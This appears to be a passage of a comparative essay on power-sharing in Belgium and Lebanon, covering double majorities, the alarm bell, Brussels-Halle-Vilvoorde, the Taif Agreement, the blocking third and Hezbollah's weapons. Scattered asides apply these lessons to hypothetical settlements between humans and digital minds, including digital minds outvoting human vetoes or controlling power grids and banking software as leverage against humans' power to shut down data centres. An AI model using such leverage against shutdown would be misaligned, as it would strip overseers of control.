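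Belgium still uses population counts to divide the 150 seats in the House of Representatives among electoral districts, and it recalculates the division every ten years. If Flanders grows faster than Wallonia, it gains seats without anyone having to ask what language the new residents speak.

### Regions and Communities

The Flemish movement mainly wanted control over language, schools and culture. The Walloons, whose coal and steel industries were in decline, wanted control over economic policy because they did not trust a Flemish majority to run it. Belgium met both demands through constitutional revisions from 1970 onwards, which created the Communities (Flemish, French and German-speaking) to run education and culture, and the Regions (Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels) to run most economic matters. Further revisions in 1980, 1988, 1993, 2001 and 2014 moved more powers away from the central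 government. Schneckener adds that the main parties were also responding to new regional parties that were winning over their voters.

The main parties split by language. The Christian Democrats divided in 1968, after a bitter dispute over the French-speaking section of the university in Leuven, a Flemish town. The liberals followed a few years later and the socialists in 1978. Stojanović (2019), in *Democracy, ethnoicracy and consociational demoicracy*, describes all national parties since the early 1970s as monolingual. That is slightly too strong, since the far-left Workers' Party runs on both sides of the language border, but every party that has governed since the splits has been monolingual. A Flemish minister who insults the Walloons loses no votes, because Walloons outside Brussels cannot vote for the minister's party.

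### Half the ministers

Article 99 of the constitution limits the cabinet to fifteen ministers and requires equal numbers of Dutch-speakers and French-speakers, so a full cabinet can have seven of each plus a prime minister. French-speakers are about 40 percent of the population but get half the posts, and they can also block cabinet decisions because the cabinet by custom decides by consensus. The 1970 reform applied the same parity to the highest courts and the upper ranks of the army.

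But Article 99 only specifies which language ministers speak. It doesn't require them to have the support of most voters in their language group. Between 2014 and 2018, the liberal MR supplied all the French-speaking ministers although it held only about a third of the French-speaking seats in the House. The other French-speaking parties were in opposition, and Flemish parties dominated the government. In Lijphart's terms, this was a weak form of grand coalition. Knappskog observes that Belgian cabinets always include both language groups but have rarely included Catholics, socialists and liberals together.

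### Working a vote through the double majority

The most sensitive laws, including those on the powers of the Regions and Communities, need a special majority. In each house of parliament, a majority of each language group must be present, a majority of the votes cast in each group must be in favour, and the yes votes from the two groups must add up to at least two thirds of all votes cast.

The constitution fixes the Senate's membership at 35 senators in the Dutch group, 24 in the French group, and one senator of the German-speaking Community, who belongs to neither group. If all 60 vote, a bill needs at least 18 votes from the Dutch group, 13 from the French group, and 40 from the two together.

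| Yes votes, Dutch group (35) | Yes votes, French group (24) | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 12 | 47 | Fails: no majority in the French group |
| 17 | 24 | 41 | Fails: no majority in the Dutch group |
| 18 | 13 | 31 | Fails: short of 40 |
| 25 | 15 | 40 | Passes |

In the first row, the bill fails despite the support of 47 of 60 senators, because twelve French-speaking senators, a fifth of the chamber, are enough to stop it. A bill that passes the Senate must meet the same test in the House.

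The German-speaking senator makes no difference to any of these results. A yes from that senator does not count towards the 40, because the senator belongs to neither group. If the senator abstains, 59 votes remain, and two thirds of 59 is 39.3, so the bill still needs 40. When some other senators are absent, the German-speaking senator's yes can make a bill harder to pass, if the rule is read literally. With 57 other votes cast, a bill needs 38 yes votes from the two groups, but it needs 39 if the German-speaking senator votes too.

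In principle, parliament could repeal this double-majority veto without the consent of most French-speakers. Istasse (2026) explains in *La suppression du Sénat ne nécessitera-t-elle vraiment que huit votes ?* that amending the constitution takes two thirds of each house but no majority within each language group. The Dutch group cannot do this alone, because it holds only 35 of 60 seats, or 58 percent. The government, where French-speakers hold half the posts, must also agree before parliament can open an article for revision. But if seats followed population, a growing population of digital minds could repeal a human veto of this kind once it outnumbered humans two to one, unless the amending procedure had its own group veto.

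### The alarm bell

For ordinary laws, Article 54 offers a weaker protection, which Belgians call the alarm bell. If three quarters of the members of one language group sign a motion declaring that a bill could gravely damage relations between the Communities, Parliament must stop work on the bill, and the cabinet has 30 days to give an opinion. The house concerned then votes on the opinion or on the bill, with any amendments. A group may use this procedure only once per bill and cannot use it against a budget.

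The alarm bell gets its force from moving a dispute from a parliament where Dutch-speakers are the majority to a cabinet where the two groups are equal. Formally it only delays the bill, which the majority can still pass a month later, but the government is likely to fall if the ministers cannot agree. Cornet (2008) therefore describes the alarm bell as mainly a deterrent.

French-speakers have rung it twice, in 1985 over a bill on a Flemish economics college and in 2010 over an electoral district. Dutch-speakers, who rarely need it, have never used it. (A separate alarm bell for religious and philosophical minorities exists in the Community parliaments. A group in the Flemish Parliament used that one in 2019, and in December 2025 the federal cabinet approved draft laws to abolish it.)

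Two uses in more than fifty years could mean that the device works as a deterrent or that it is too dangerous to use. The dispute that led to its second use suggests that both explanations are partly right.

### Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde

Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde was an electoral district that joined bilingual Brussels to 35 surrounding municipalities in Flanders. French-speakers in those municipalities could therefore vote for French-speaking parties based in Brussels, unlike French-speakers elsewhere in Flanders. Flemish politicians saw this as a breach of the language border, while French-speaking politicians saw it as one of the few remaining protections for French-speakers whom the border had left in Flanders.

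On 7 November 2007, the Flemish members of a House committee used their majority to vote for splitting the district. French-speaking parties could have prepared to ring the alarm bell, but according to Cornet they feared that this would bring down the government. They used a milder procedure instead. Any parliament in Belgium can declare, by a three-quarters vote, that a bill in another parliament seriously harms its interests. The two parliaments then have 60 days to negotiate. If they fail, the Senate has 30 days to give an opinion, and a committee of federal, regional and Community ministers has another 30 days to seek a consensus. The outcome is not binding, and the bill then proceeds.

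Since Belgium has several parliaments, French-speakers could renew the delay each time it expired by objecting through a different one. The French Community's parliament objected first. The day after its delay expired in May 2008, the assembly for French-speakers in Brussels filed a new objection. The Walloon parliament followed in 2009, and then the parliament of the German-speaking Community. Together they delayed the bill for more than two years.

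The delay produced no agreement, and in April 2010 a Flemish liberal party left the federal government over the lack of progress. The government resigned. French-speaking members invoked the alarm-bell procedure a few days later, but there was no longer a working cabinet to consider it, and an election followed in June. The parties settled the dispute as part of a wider deal in 2011, and parliament split the district in 2012. Voters in the six suburbs with French-language services kept the right to vote for Brussels candidates. The vetoes therefore protected the French-speakers, who got a negotiated outcome instead of one imposed by a simple majority. The process took nearly five years, during which a government fell and Belgium went through the longest federal government formation in its history.

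### Months and years without a government

After the June 2010 election, the largest party in Flanders was the N-VA, a nationalist party that wants Flemish independence in the long run. The largest in Wallonia was the Socialist Party. A new government without the N-VA took office 541 days after the election. Negotiators reached the last big agreement, on the budget, the day after Standard & Poor's downgraded Belgium's credit rating.

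Belgium's next record, about 650 days without a government that had a majority in parliament, began with a dispute that had little to do with language. The N-VA left the government in December 2018 over a United Nations agreement on migration. After the May 2019 election, the parties took 494 days to form a seven-party coalition. The formation after the June 2024 election was shorter, at about eight months.

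Power-sharing is only partly to blame for Belgium's difficulty in forming and keeping governments. The governing coalition broke up over migration in 2018, and many European countries with proportional representation now struggle to form coalitions. But Belgium's party system, split by language, makes the problem worse. It produces two sets of winners, who have campaigned in different languages on different promises, and nearly doubles the number of parties in coalition talks.

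These long gaps did less damage than they might have because a caretaker government kept paying the bills under temporary budgets, while the Regions and Communities kept running schools, roads and most economic policy. Lijphart puts little emphasis on this advantage of autonomy in his theory, and it has a drawback. He expected the harm from deadlock to push leaders towards compromise, but leaders can hold out for longer when most public services carry on.

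### Dutch-speakers in Brussels

Dutch-speakers are the majority in Belgium but a small minority in Brussels. Their protections there correspond to those French-speakers have nationally, but are much greater relative to their numbers.

The law reserves 17 of the Brussels parliament's 89 seats for Dutch-speakers and 72 for French-speakers. In 2009 and 2014, Dutch-speaking lists won little more than a tenth of the vote, so a Dutch-speaking seat took only a little more than half as many votes as a French-speaking one. Their share of the vote has risen since. The Brussels government has two Dutch-speaking and two French-speaking ministers under a minister-president, who has always been a French-speaker. To take office, the government needs a majority in both of the parliament's language groups.

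The number of Dutch-speaking seats used to depend on votes, and in 1999 Dutch-speakers won 11 of the 75 seats. Six of them could then have prevented any government from forming. Politicians fixed the number at 17 from the 2004 election onwards, partly because they feared that the far-right Vlaams Blok would win six seats and use them to paralyse the city. Giving a very small group a veto also gives one to whichever party wins most of the group's seats, and the usual remedy is to increase the group's representation even further.

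Candidates in Brussels must register as Dutch-speaking or French-speaking, but any voter may choose either set of lists on polling day. The city therefore doesn't have to classify its residents, many of whom speak neither language at home. French-speakers can also help choose the Dutch-speaking members, and they have a reason to do so while those seats take fewer votes to win. This has caused complaints, but French-speakers have not taken over the Dutch-speaking seats. If humans had reserved seats in a parliament with a far larger digital electorate, the same rule could let digital voters choose the human members.

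The aftermath of the June 2024 election showed how long the double majority can delay a Brussels government. The French-speaking Socialist Party refused to govern with the N-VA, and the Flemish liberals, now called Anders, insisted on including it. Seven parties reached a deal on 12 February 2026, as Belga News Agency's *Brussels parties reach coalition agreement 613 days after elections* reports. The process took over ten weeks longer than the federal record. Three attempts with the same seven parties had already failed, according to Brussels Signal's *Brussels agrees on government after 613 days of deadlock* (2026). A deal became possible when Anders dropped its condition about the N-VA. The parties then met in a three-day conclave and agreed on a path to a balanced budget by 2029.

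Two days after the deal, parliament elected a government under the French-speaking liberal Boris Dilliès. The Brussels Times' *Brussels ministers elected by new Parliament* (2026) reports that 41 French-speaking and nine Dutch-speaking members signed in support of it. Nine is the smallest possible majority of the 17 Dutch-speaking members. One of the four Dutch-speaking parties in the coalition, the Christian Democrats, had a single seat, so one member of the 89-seat parliament could have blocked the government.

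French-speakers in Brussels tolerate the city's guarantees for Dutch-speakers largely because French-speakers benefit from parity in the federal cabinet. If they attacked those guarantees, Flemish politicians could attack the French-speakers' guarantees at the federal level. Each large group is a minority somewhere that matters to it, so each has a reason to respect the other's protections. I doubt this balance would be easy to copy for humans and digital minds, because a digital population that was far larger overall might not be a minority anywhere it cared about.

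### The German-speaking Community

The German-speakers have a lot of self-government for a group of 80,000 people. Their 25-member parliament and their government run their schools and cultural policy and exercise several powers that Wallonia has handed over. They have very little power in federal politics. They form no language group, so they cannot trigger the alarm-bell procedure or block a special law. Under Article 99, a German-speaker could join the cabinet only as prime minister or by counting as a French-speaker or Dutch-speaker.

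The German-speaking Community's autonomy has weaker legal protection than that of the two larger communities. Changing the composition of the Flemish or French Community's parliament generally takes a special majority, but an ordinary law is enough to change that of the German-speaking Community's parliament.

German speakers' only guaranteed place in federal politics is their seat in the Senate, which the current government plans to abolish. Istasse reports that their senator, Liesa Scholzen, asked parliament to include a guaranteed House seat in the reform. Prime Minister Bart De Wever refused, saying this would raise many other questions, but promised to look for a solution once parliament had voted for abolition. In July 2026, the House completed the fourth of eight planned votes without the issue being settled, according to BRF's *Vierte Station auf dem "Kreuzweg"* (2026). De Wever said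 that officials were studying several options, including a separate German-speaking electoral district.

The German-speaking community's population of 80,000 entitles it to almost exactly one of the House's 150 seats, so giving it one would not be a special favour. Its voters are now part of the much larger district of Liège, where a German-speaker needs a good place on a French-speaking party's list to win a seat.

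Belgium's guarantees thus reflect each group's bargaining power at least as much as its need. Unlike the German-speakers, the French-speakers could bring the state to a halt if they lost their veto. The German-speaking parliament delayed the Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde bill, but that helped the French-speakers in their dispute with the Dutch-speakers. So far the large groups have treated the German-speakers well and added to their autonomy over the years. Humans would make up the same share of the population as German-speakers do in Belgium if there were about 150 digital minds per human.

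### Why Belgium holds together

Belgium's power-sharing is commonly said to have lasted because the country has had little violence, plenty of money and a capital that neither side can give up. Violence has indeed been rare. The best-known death in the language conflict is that of Jacques Georgin, a French-speaking party activist who died after Flemish militants attacked him in 1970. Schneckener counts Belgium as one of two successes among six cases of power-sharing. But Belgium was largely peaceful before 1970, so its institutions have never had to stop a war, and their survival is weak evidence that they could.

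For decades, leaders often settled disputes between the language groups by matching a project in one half of the country with a similar one in the other, whether or not anyone needed it. This spending contributed to a public debt that passed 130 percent of national income in the early 1990s. Flanders is now richer than Wallonia, and many Flemish politicians resent the billions of euros that flow south each year through taxes and social security.

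Brussels probably best explains why Belgium has not split. It houses the Flemish government, but its French-speaking majority would be unlikely to join an independent Flanders. Either side would risk losing the city if it left. Brussels has also caused some of the worst disputes between the two language groups.

Belgians' loyalties and disagreements also cross the language border. In a 1995 survey that Knappskog reports, 52 percent of Flemings and 65 percent of Walloons identified first with Belgium, while 25 and 18 percent identified first with their own region. Knappskog also points out that Belgium meets Lijphart's 1985 conditions no better than South Africa did. The 1985 list left out a condition from the 1977 version, divisions that cut across one another, and Belgium has many of these.

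Stojanović is more pessimistic and sees Belgium drifting towards "ethnoicracy", in which ethnic blocs share power and marginalise anyone outside them. The German-speakers' position and the long government formations both fit that description. The latest federal crisis fits it less well, because the dispute is over taxes and spending and has Dutch-speakers and French-speakers on both sides. De Wever offered to resign on 2 November 2026, after the five coalition parties failed to agree on a budget. The Flemish socialists, the Flemish Christian Democrats and the French-speaking centrists wanted higher taxes on the wealthy, while the French-speaking liberals and De Wever's own Flemish nationalists opposed them, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian PM De Wever to offer resignation to King after failed budget talks* (2026). De Wever has called the parties back for talks on 7 December and set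 a deadline of 31 December, according to The Straits Times' *Belgium's PM calls coalition budget talks for Monday* (2026).

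## Lebanon: fixed shares and no census since 1932

Lebanon's segments are religious communities, known as sects, and the state recognises 18 of them. The last census to count their members was in 1932, under French rule. Belgium has stopped counting the speakers of each language, but it still counts residents every ten years and moves parliamentary seats to the places that have grown. Lebanon makes no such adjustment, and the balance of seats between Christians and Muslims has changed only once since independence, at the end of a civil war that killed roughly 150,000 people.

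### The National Pact

In 1943, as Lebanon became independent, two politicians made an unwritten agreement, known as the National Pact, on how its sects would share power. Bechara el-Khoury, who became president, belonged to the Maronites, the largest Christian community. Riad el-Solh, who became prime minister, was a Sunni Muslim. Under the pact, Christians would stop looking to France for protection, and Muslims would stop seeking union with Syria. The custom that followed reserves the presidency for a Maronite, the premiership for a Sunni and the speakership of parliament for a Shia Muslim.

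Christians also got six seats in parliament for every five that went to Muslims, who were counted as including the Druze. The number of seats was therefore always a multiple of 11. From 1960 it was 99, with 54 Christians and 45 Muslims. Like Belgium's system, this is a corporate consociation, since the rules name the groups. But in Lebanon, voters of every sect in a district help fill each sect's seats, so a Maronite candidate may need Sunni votes to win.

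The ratio supposedly came from the 1932 census, but the census supports it only loosely. The Monthly's *The Lebanese and Their Sects* lists residents and emigrants separately. About 392,000 residents were Christian and 386,000 were Muslim or Druze. Among emigrants, Christians outnumbered Muslims and Druze by about 215,000 to 36,000. Counting only residents would have justified nearly equal shares, while including all the emigrants would have justified slightly more than seven Christian seats to five. In 1943 the acting president proposed something close to the second ratio, with 32 Christian seats to 22. Muslims threatened to boycott the election, and a compromise gave the two sides 30 and 25.

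The six-to-five ratio was thus partly a political bargain about who counted as Lebanese. Digital minds would raise a similar but harder question, because a copy that has sat unused in storage for years is at least as remote from public life as an emigrant in São Paulo.

### Ninety-four years without a count

After 1932, the Muslim population grew much faster than the Christian one, mostly because of higher Muslim birth rates and Christian emigration. According to The Monthly, the number of registered Maronites rose about two and a half times between 1932 and 2006, while the number of registered Shia rose eightfold. By 2006, Christians were 35 percent of registered citizens.

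More recent estimates put Christians at between 30 and 35 percent. Annahar's *New report reveals substantial demographic changes in Lebanon* (2019) cites an estimate by the research firm Information International that Christians were 30.6 percent of all Lebanese nationals in 2018, including those abroad. Another firm, Statistics Lebanon, estimated 31.7 percent in 2022. Christians made up about 34 percent of that year's electoral roll, but the roll still listed many people who had died or emigrated long ago. In 2023 the caretaker prime minister, Najib Mikati, cited a figure of 19.4 percent from a report he would not identify. The researchers whom the newspaper L'Orient-Le Jour consulted rejected the figure, according to L'Orient Today's *Mikati says ‘Christians constitute 19.4 percent of Lebanon’s population’*.

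It is even less clear when Muslims became the majority. *The Lebanese census of 1932 revisited* (Maktabi, 1999) argues that Muslims have been the majority since France created the modern state in 1920, and that there was "no demographic rationale for Christian political dominance". The historian Alexandre Abi Younes says that Muslim voters have outnumbered Christian voters only since 1994. The dates probably differ partly because the electoral roll includes emigrants and leaves out children.

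Governments have deliberately avoided a new census. Country Studies attributes this to Christian fears, above all among Maronites, that they would lose their privileges if a Muslim majority became official. Rabih Haber, who runs Statistics Lebanon, defends the arrangement in The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement*. He argues that Lebanon is a reconciliation between Christians and Muslims, and that basing shares on true numbers would end it. Maktabi replies that the fear is overblown because everyone knows that Muslims are more numerous.

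An official count might tell the Lebanese little they don't already know, but it could give each growing sect a new figure to bargain with every ten years. Without one, leaders can treat the shares as a settled agreement. But a sect that has outgrown its share has no regular way to ask for more. Applicants for citizenship must also still trace their family to the 1932 registers, and voters must vote where that census registered their ancestors, which for some means travelling for hours.

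### Did the frozen ratio cause the war?

By the early 1970s, many Muslims believed they were a majority, but they had 45 of the 99 seats in parliament. The presidency was also closed to them, and the president chose the prime minister and dominated the government. The Shia were the poorest of the large sects and held the weakest of the three main offices. A coalition of left-wing and mostly Muslim parties, led by the Druze politician Kamal Jumblatt, demanded an end to sectarian allocation. Christian leaders feared that one concession would lead to more.

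Lebanon was also becoming a battlefield for its neighbours. Under a 1969 agreement, it let Palestinian armed groups operate from its territory, and more fighters arrived after Jordan expelled them in 1970 and 1971. They attacked Israel, which struck back at Lebanon. Most Christian leaders wanted the army to restrain the Palestinians, while many Muslims sympathised with them, so the army did little. The war began in April 1975 after Christian gunmen killed a busload of mostly Palestinian passengers in Beirut. Syria sent in its army the following year, and Israel invaded in 1978 and again in 1982.

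In *Democracy in Plural Societies*, published two years into the war, Lijphart mostly blamed these outside pressures. He counted three decades of fairly stable democracy as a success for power-sharing, but conceded that the fixed six-to-five ratio and reserved presidency were serious flaws. The political scientist Michael Hudson had argued in 1976 that the system itself was at fault, because a cartel of sect leaders could not respond to the demands of such a fast-changing society. In 2000, Brenda Seaver sided largely with Lijphart, arguing that regional conflict had destroyed a workable system.

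The best evidence that the seat ratio was not the main cause of the war is that an offer to equalize it did not stop the fighting. In February 1976, ten months into the war, Lebanon's president announced a reform plan, brokered with Syria, that would have given Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats. The war went on for another fourteen years and ended with the same equal split. By 1976, Jumblatt's coalition wanted far more than equal seats, and the armed groups had their own reasons to continue.

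Outside pressure is not a complete explanation either. The Palestinian question did so much damage because Lebanese Christians and Muslims tended to take opposite sides on it, and the grievance over shares gave foreign powers willing allies in the country. Lijphart's list of favourable conditions includes an external threat that all segments see as a danger, but in Lebanon one segment often looked for protection to a power that another feared. The frozen ratio probably made the country more fragile, but it might have survived much longer in a quieter region.

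### The Taif Agreement

In 1989 the surviving members of a parliament elected in 1972 met in Taif, Saudi Arabia, to negotiate an end to the war. The *Taif Accords* (UN Peacemaker, 2024) divide parliament's seats equally between Christians and Muslims, and then among the sects within each half in proportion to their size. They raise the number of seats to 108, which parliament soon increased to 128, or 64 for each side.

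The agreement also moved executive power from the Maronite president to the cabinet as a whole. The president can chair cabinet meetings but cannot vote, and must name the prime minister whom parliament prefers. The Sunni prime minister and the Shia speaker both gained power. The speaker now serves for parliament's full term, and Nabih Berri has held the post since 1992.

Equal shares matched the population no better than the old ratio had in the 1970s. The table compares the larger sects' shares of registered citizens, including emigrants, with the seats they have held since 1992.

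| Sect | Citizens, 1932 | Citizens, 2006 | Seats (of 128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maronite | 34% | 19% | 34 (27%) |
| Sunni | 19% | 29% | 27 (21%) |
| Shia | 16% | 29% | 27 (21%) |
| Greek Orthodox | 13% | 7% | 14 (11%) |
| Greek Catholic | 7% | 4% | 8 (6%) |
| Druze | 6% | 5% | 8 (6%) |

Christians have about twice as many seats per person as Muslims. But parity has an advantage over the old six-to-five ratio because it isn't presented as a measure of population. According to an essay in Jadaliyya, Taif ended the Maronites' claim to lead Lebanon as its largest minority, while guaranteeing the country to all its communities whatever their numbers. A new census could show that the old ratio was wrong, but it couldn't refute the case for equal shares, which is that neither half should rule the other.

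Taif was meant to be temporary. It calls the abolition of political sectarianism "a fundamental national objective" and provides for a national council to plan it in stages. Once voters had elected a parliament without sectarian quotas, a new senate would represent the religious communities, but only on crucial questions. The text sets no deadline for any of this, and none of it has happened. It did give the militias six months to hand over their weapons, and most did. The *Taif Accord* page of the University of Notre Dame's Peace Accords Matrix scores implementation after ten years at 59 out of 100.

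Lebanon has not phased out the quotas because every member of parliament holds a sectarian seat, and the parties that would have to abolish the system owe their position to it. A settlement between humans and digital minds that promised to move from fixed shares to equal votes "when conditions allow" would probably also fail to make the change unless it named a date or a measurable trigger.

### Eleven ministers out of thirty

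Taif gives no sect an explicit veto, but it sets three thresholds for the cabinet. Two thirds of the ministers must be present for it to meet. If they cannot reach consensus on a major decision, such as one on war, the budget, election law or citizenship, two thirds must approve it. The cabinet falls if it loses more than a third of its members.

In a cabinet of 30, two thirds is 20 ministers. A group of ten can do little by itself, because the other 20 can still meet, decide and govern. A group of eleven can prevent all three, because only 19 ministers remain.

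| Ministers acting together | If they stay away | If they vote no on a major issue | If they resign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The other 20 can meet | It can pass with 20 votes | The cabinet survives |
| 11 | No quorum | It fails with 19 votes | The cabinet falls |

Lebanese politicians call these eleven seats the blocking third. Hezbollah, a Shia party with its own armed force, and its allies began demanding one in 2006. All five Shia ministers and a Christian ally then resigned from a cabinet of 24. The cabinet stayed in office because it took nine resignations to bring it down. The opposition argued that a government without Shia ministers was still illegitimate, because Taif denies legitimacy to any authority that violates the sects' coexistence.

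The dispute lasted eighteen months. In May 2008 the cabinet moved against Hezbollah's private telephone network, and Hezbollah's fighters responded by seizing much of west Beirut. Dozens of people died. The cabinet withdrew its decision, and the parties met in Doha, Qatar, where they agreed on a 30-member cabinet with 16 ministers for the parliamentary majority, 11 for the opposition and three for the new president. The majority could pass ordinary business alone, but on major issues, even with the president's ministers, it was one vote short of the required two-thirds.

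The Doha Agreement settled the make-up of one cabinet, but the blocking third became a standard demand in later negotiations. The opposition got only ten ministers in the next cabinet, formed in 2009. When they resigned in January 2011, a minister from the president's share joined them, and the government fell.

The blocking third differs from the mutual veto in Lijphart's theory because any alliance with enough ministers can use it. Hezbollah's allies in 2008 included the Free Patriotic Movement, a large Christian party. Each of the two main blocs therefore had Christian and Muslim members, which made it harder for the dispute to become a war between faiths. But a sect without allies has no blocking third, even when its vital interests are at stake.

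### Vacant offices and a financial collapse

Presidential elections are just as easy to obstruct. Parliament elects the president, and by established practice 86 of its 128 members must attend, so 43 can prevent a vote by staying away. Lebanon had no president for six months before the Doha Agreement, for 29 months from May 2014, and for 26 months from the end of October 2022.

Belgium's long gaps without a government did limited harm because its Regions and Communities kept public services running. Lebanon's sects run courts and many schools, but they have no regional governments with tax revenues and power stations. During the last presidential vacancy, Lebanon had only a caretaker government to deal with one of the worst financial crises of modern times.

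The crisis began in 2019. For years, the central bank had paid banks very high interest to bring in dollars, which it used to defend a fixed exchange rate while the government ran large deficits. When the inflow slowed, banks stopped letting depositors withdraw their savings. The state defaulted on its foreign debt in March 2020, and the currency eventually lost more than 98 percent of its value. In 2021, the World Bank judged that the collapse might be among the three most severe worldwide since the mid-nineteenth century.

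The parties had treated ministries as property to divide among themselves, and each used jobs and contracts to reward its followers, so cutting waste meant reducing some party's share. Power-sharing was not the source of the central bank's scheme, and the war in neighbouring Syria also hurt Lebanon. But because nearly every large party had been in government, voters could not punish those responsible by electing an opposition. In October 2019, large crowds of protesters chanted "all of them means all of them". A grand coalition removes the fear of permanent exclusion, but it also makes leaders hard to replace, which can matter as much to their own segment as to the others.

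The deadlock over the presidency ended on 9 January 2025, soon after a war in which Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. Joseph Aoun, the army commander, got 71 votes in the first round, too few to win. Hezbollah and Berri's party, Amal, then backed him, and he won the second round with 99. The new prime minister, Nawaf Salam, a former president of the International Court of Justice, formed a cabinet of 24 in February 2025. No bloc, including Hezbollah and Amal together, had the nine ministers needed for a blocking third.

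### A segment with its own army

Hezbollah grew out of the Shia resistance to Israel's 1982 invasion, with Iranian money and weapons. It kept its arms after Taif because it was fighting the Israeli forces that still occupied southern Lebanon, and it did not give them up when those forces left in 2000. Hezbollah offered many Shia protection that the state had never given them, but it also left other sects sharing a government with a partner that could start a war without asking them.

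*Lebanon's Hezbollah Showdown Moves From the Cabinet to the Street* (Cruise, 2026) describes how the cabinet has been trying to change this since the summer of 2025. In August 2025, the government decided that only official state forces should have weapons, and Shia ministers walked out. In September, a Hezbollah minister argued that any decision made without Shia ministers would be void under the power-sharing system. In January 2026, the army reported that it controlled the area south of the Litani River, near the Israeli border, but Hezbollah refused to cooperate further north.

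On 2 March 2026, Hezbollah fired on Israel in support of Iran, and Lebanon's cabinet banned the group's military activities the same day. The attack brought Lebanon into a war that had killed more than 2,100 people by mid-April. The United States brokered an agreement in June under which Israeli troops are to withdraw in stages as Hezbollah disarms. Foreign troops may verify the process. *Lebanon, Israel agree shortlist of countries that could send troops* (Gebeily, 2026) reports that the United States will choose which countries send them. Hezbollah rejects the agreement and says it will not disarm while Israel occupies Lebanese land.

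The latest confrontation began on 1 December 2026, when the cabinet sent a case about a truckload of Hezbollah's explosives to a state security court that allows no appeal. Hezbollah's two ministers walked out and its supporters blocked roads for days. But Amal's ministers stayed, and Berri promised they would not leave the government, according to Naharnet's *Berri rejects street escalation, vows Amal ministers will not quit* (2026). This weakens the claim that the cabinet is acting without the Shia. Salam has refused to reverse the March ban and called protesters' trampling on a poster of the Taif Agreement "high treason", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanese PM Calls Hezbollah Protesters’ Insult to Taif Agreement ‘High Treason’* (2026).

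The cabinet has taken every major decision on Hezbollah's weapons over the objections of Hezbollah's ministers, but the group still has its weapons. The army has fewer than 80,000 personnel, who earn about 30 percent of their pay before 2019, and Cruise reports that analysts disagree over whether it would obey an order to disarm Hezbollah by force. Naharnet's *Aoun says disarming Hezbollah has requirements to fulfill* (2026) reports that Aoun calls the army the only force that belongs to no sect. However, its soldiers come from every sect, and it split along sectarian lines in 1976 and 1984.

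Hezbollah's weapons gave it a veto outside the constitution, and in 2008 it used them to obtain a constitutional veto as well. Any segment that controls something the state cannot do without may be able to gain a veto in the same way. Digital minds might control the power grid or the software that runs the banks, and humans might control the switch that turns off a data centre. A treaty that divided seats but did not cover these kinds of control would leave out much of the real balance of power.

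### The postponed election

Lebanon was due to elect a new parliament in May 2026. On 9 March, a week after the war began, the sitting parliament extended its own term by two years, so the next election is due in 2028. The parliament elected in 2009 also extended its term, because of the war in Syria (Elimam and Choukeir, 2026, *Lebanon parliament extends its own mandate for two years as war intensifies*). Libnanews' *Prolonger le Parlement jusqu’en 2030 ?* (2026) reports that an extension beyond 2028 has been discussed but not decided.

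The main Christian parties lost the vote, 76 to 41 with four abstentions. They accepted that an election was impossible during the bombing but wanted a shorter delay, according to L'Orient Today (2026). Half the seats belong to Christians, but Lebanon's parliament has no equivalent of Belgium's double majority, so some Christian members can join Muslim ones to outvote the largest Christian parties. Parity without a group veto protects a segment only while its members vote together. That protection also depends on who elects those members, and Christian parties have long complained that Muslim voters choose some of the Christians.

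### Religious courts

Lebanon has no civil marriage law. Each recognised sect has authority over its members' marriages, divorces and custody disputes, under 15 separate bodies of family law, and the state enforces the rulings of the sects' courts. This is segmental autonomy in its personal form, because the rules follow members of a sect wherever they live. In *On the Development of the Concept of Consociational Democracy*, Bishara (2018) reports that the Lebanese scholar Antoine Messarra sees this arrangement as a federalism of persons, with sects in place of Swiss cantons. Bishara objects that the Austrian socialists who devised personal autonomy around 1900 meant it for nationalities and did not think that religious communities should have it beyond strictly religious matters.

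The sects' autonomy spares parliament some bitter arguments. Sunni, Shia and Catholic clergy do not have to agree on divorce, since each applies its own rules. The Taif Agreement entrenched this autonomy by letting the heads of sects challenge laws on personal status and religious education before a constitutional council.

Lebanon's sectarian system burdens individuals. A child takes the father's sect at birth. A Catholic couple can seek an annulment but not a divorce, so some spouses change religion to end a marriage. Some Sunni fathers who have only daughters register as Shia, because Shia law lets daughters inherit ahead of their uncles. Human Rights Watch reviewed hundreds of rulings for a 2015 report and found that all the sects' laws discriminated against women, especially over divorce and custody.

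Since 2009, Lebanese citizens have been able to remove their sect from the civil register, but every seat in parliament belongs to a sect, so people without one have no seat to run for. Couples who want a civil marriage usually fly to Cyprus, since Lebanon recognises civil marriages from abroad. In 2013, Kholoud Sukkarieh and Nidal Darwish, who had removed their sects from the register, had their civil marriage in Lebanon officially registered. They relied on a 1936 decree that provided for a community for people outside the religious ones. The state has never set up that community, and later couples have struggled to register civil marriages contracted in Lebanon.

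In 1998, 21 of Lebanon's 30 cabinet ministers voted for optional civil marriage, one more than the required two thirds. Religious leaders of several faiths protested, since they agreed on keeping control of marriage even though they disagreed about marriage itself. The prime minister refused to send the bill to parliament. Any segment with power over its own members, human or digital, would need to give those who dislike its rules a way out.

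### Palestinian refugees

About 100,000 Palestinians fled to Lebanon during the war of 1948. They and their descendants now number about 250,000, according to the official figure in L'Orient Today, but a government-backed count in 2017 found only 174,000 in the camps and settlements it surveyed. Lebanon has not held a census of its own citizens since 1932. Most of the Palestinians were born in Lebanon to parents who were also born there, but very few are citizens.

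Most Palestinians in Lebanon are also Sunni Muslims, and fear for the sectarian balance has helped to exclude them. The Taif Agreement rules out partition and *tawtin*, the permanent settlement of Palestinians in Lebanon, and the constitution repeats the ban on settlement. Palestinians cannot practise several professions, including medicine and law. A 2001 law also prevents them from buying property, because it bars ownership by anyone without the nationality of a recognised state and any ownership that would conflict with the ban on settlement.

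There are other reasons for the policy. Palestinian leaders also oppose permanent settlement, because it could weaken the refugees' claim to return to their homes, and many Lebanese remember the part Palestinian fighters played in the war. But Lebanon's treatment of other newcomers suggests that the balance matters a great deal. In the 1950s, it gave citizenship to many Christian Palestinians but far fewer Muslim ones. A 1994 decree naturalised more than 150,000 people, nearly four fifths of them Muslim by The Monthly's count, and Christian groups challenged it in court. A 2015 law that Christian parties had wanted made it easier for descendants of emigrants to claim citizenship. Lebanese women still cannot pass their nationality to children with foreign fathers, and politicians who defend this rule often mention Palestinian and Syrian husbands.

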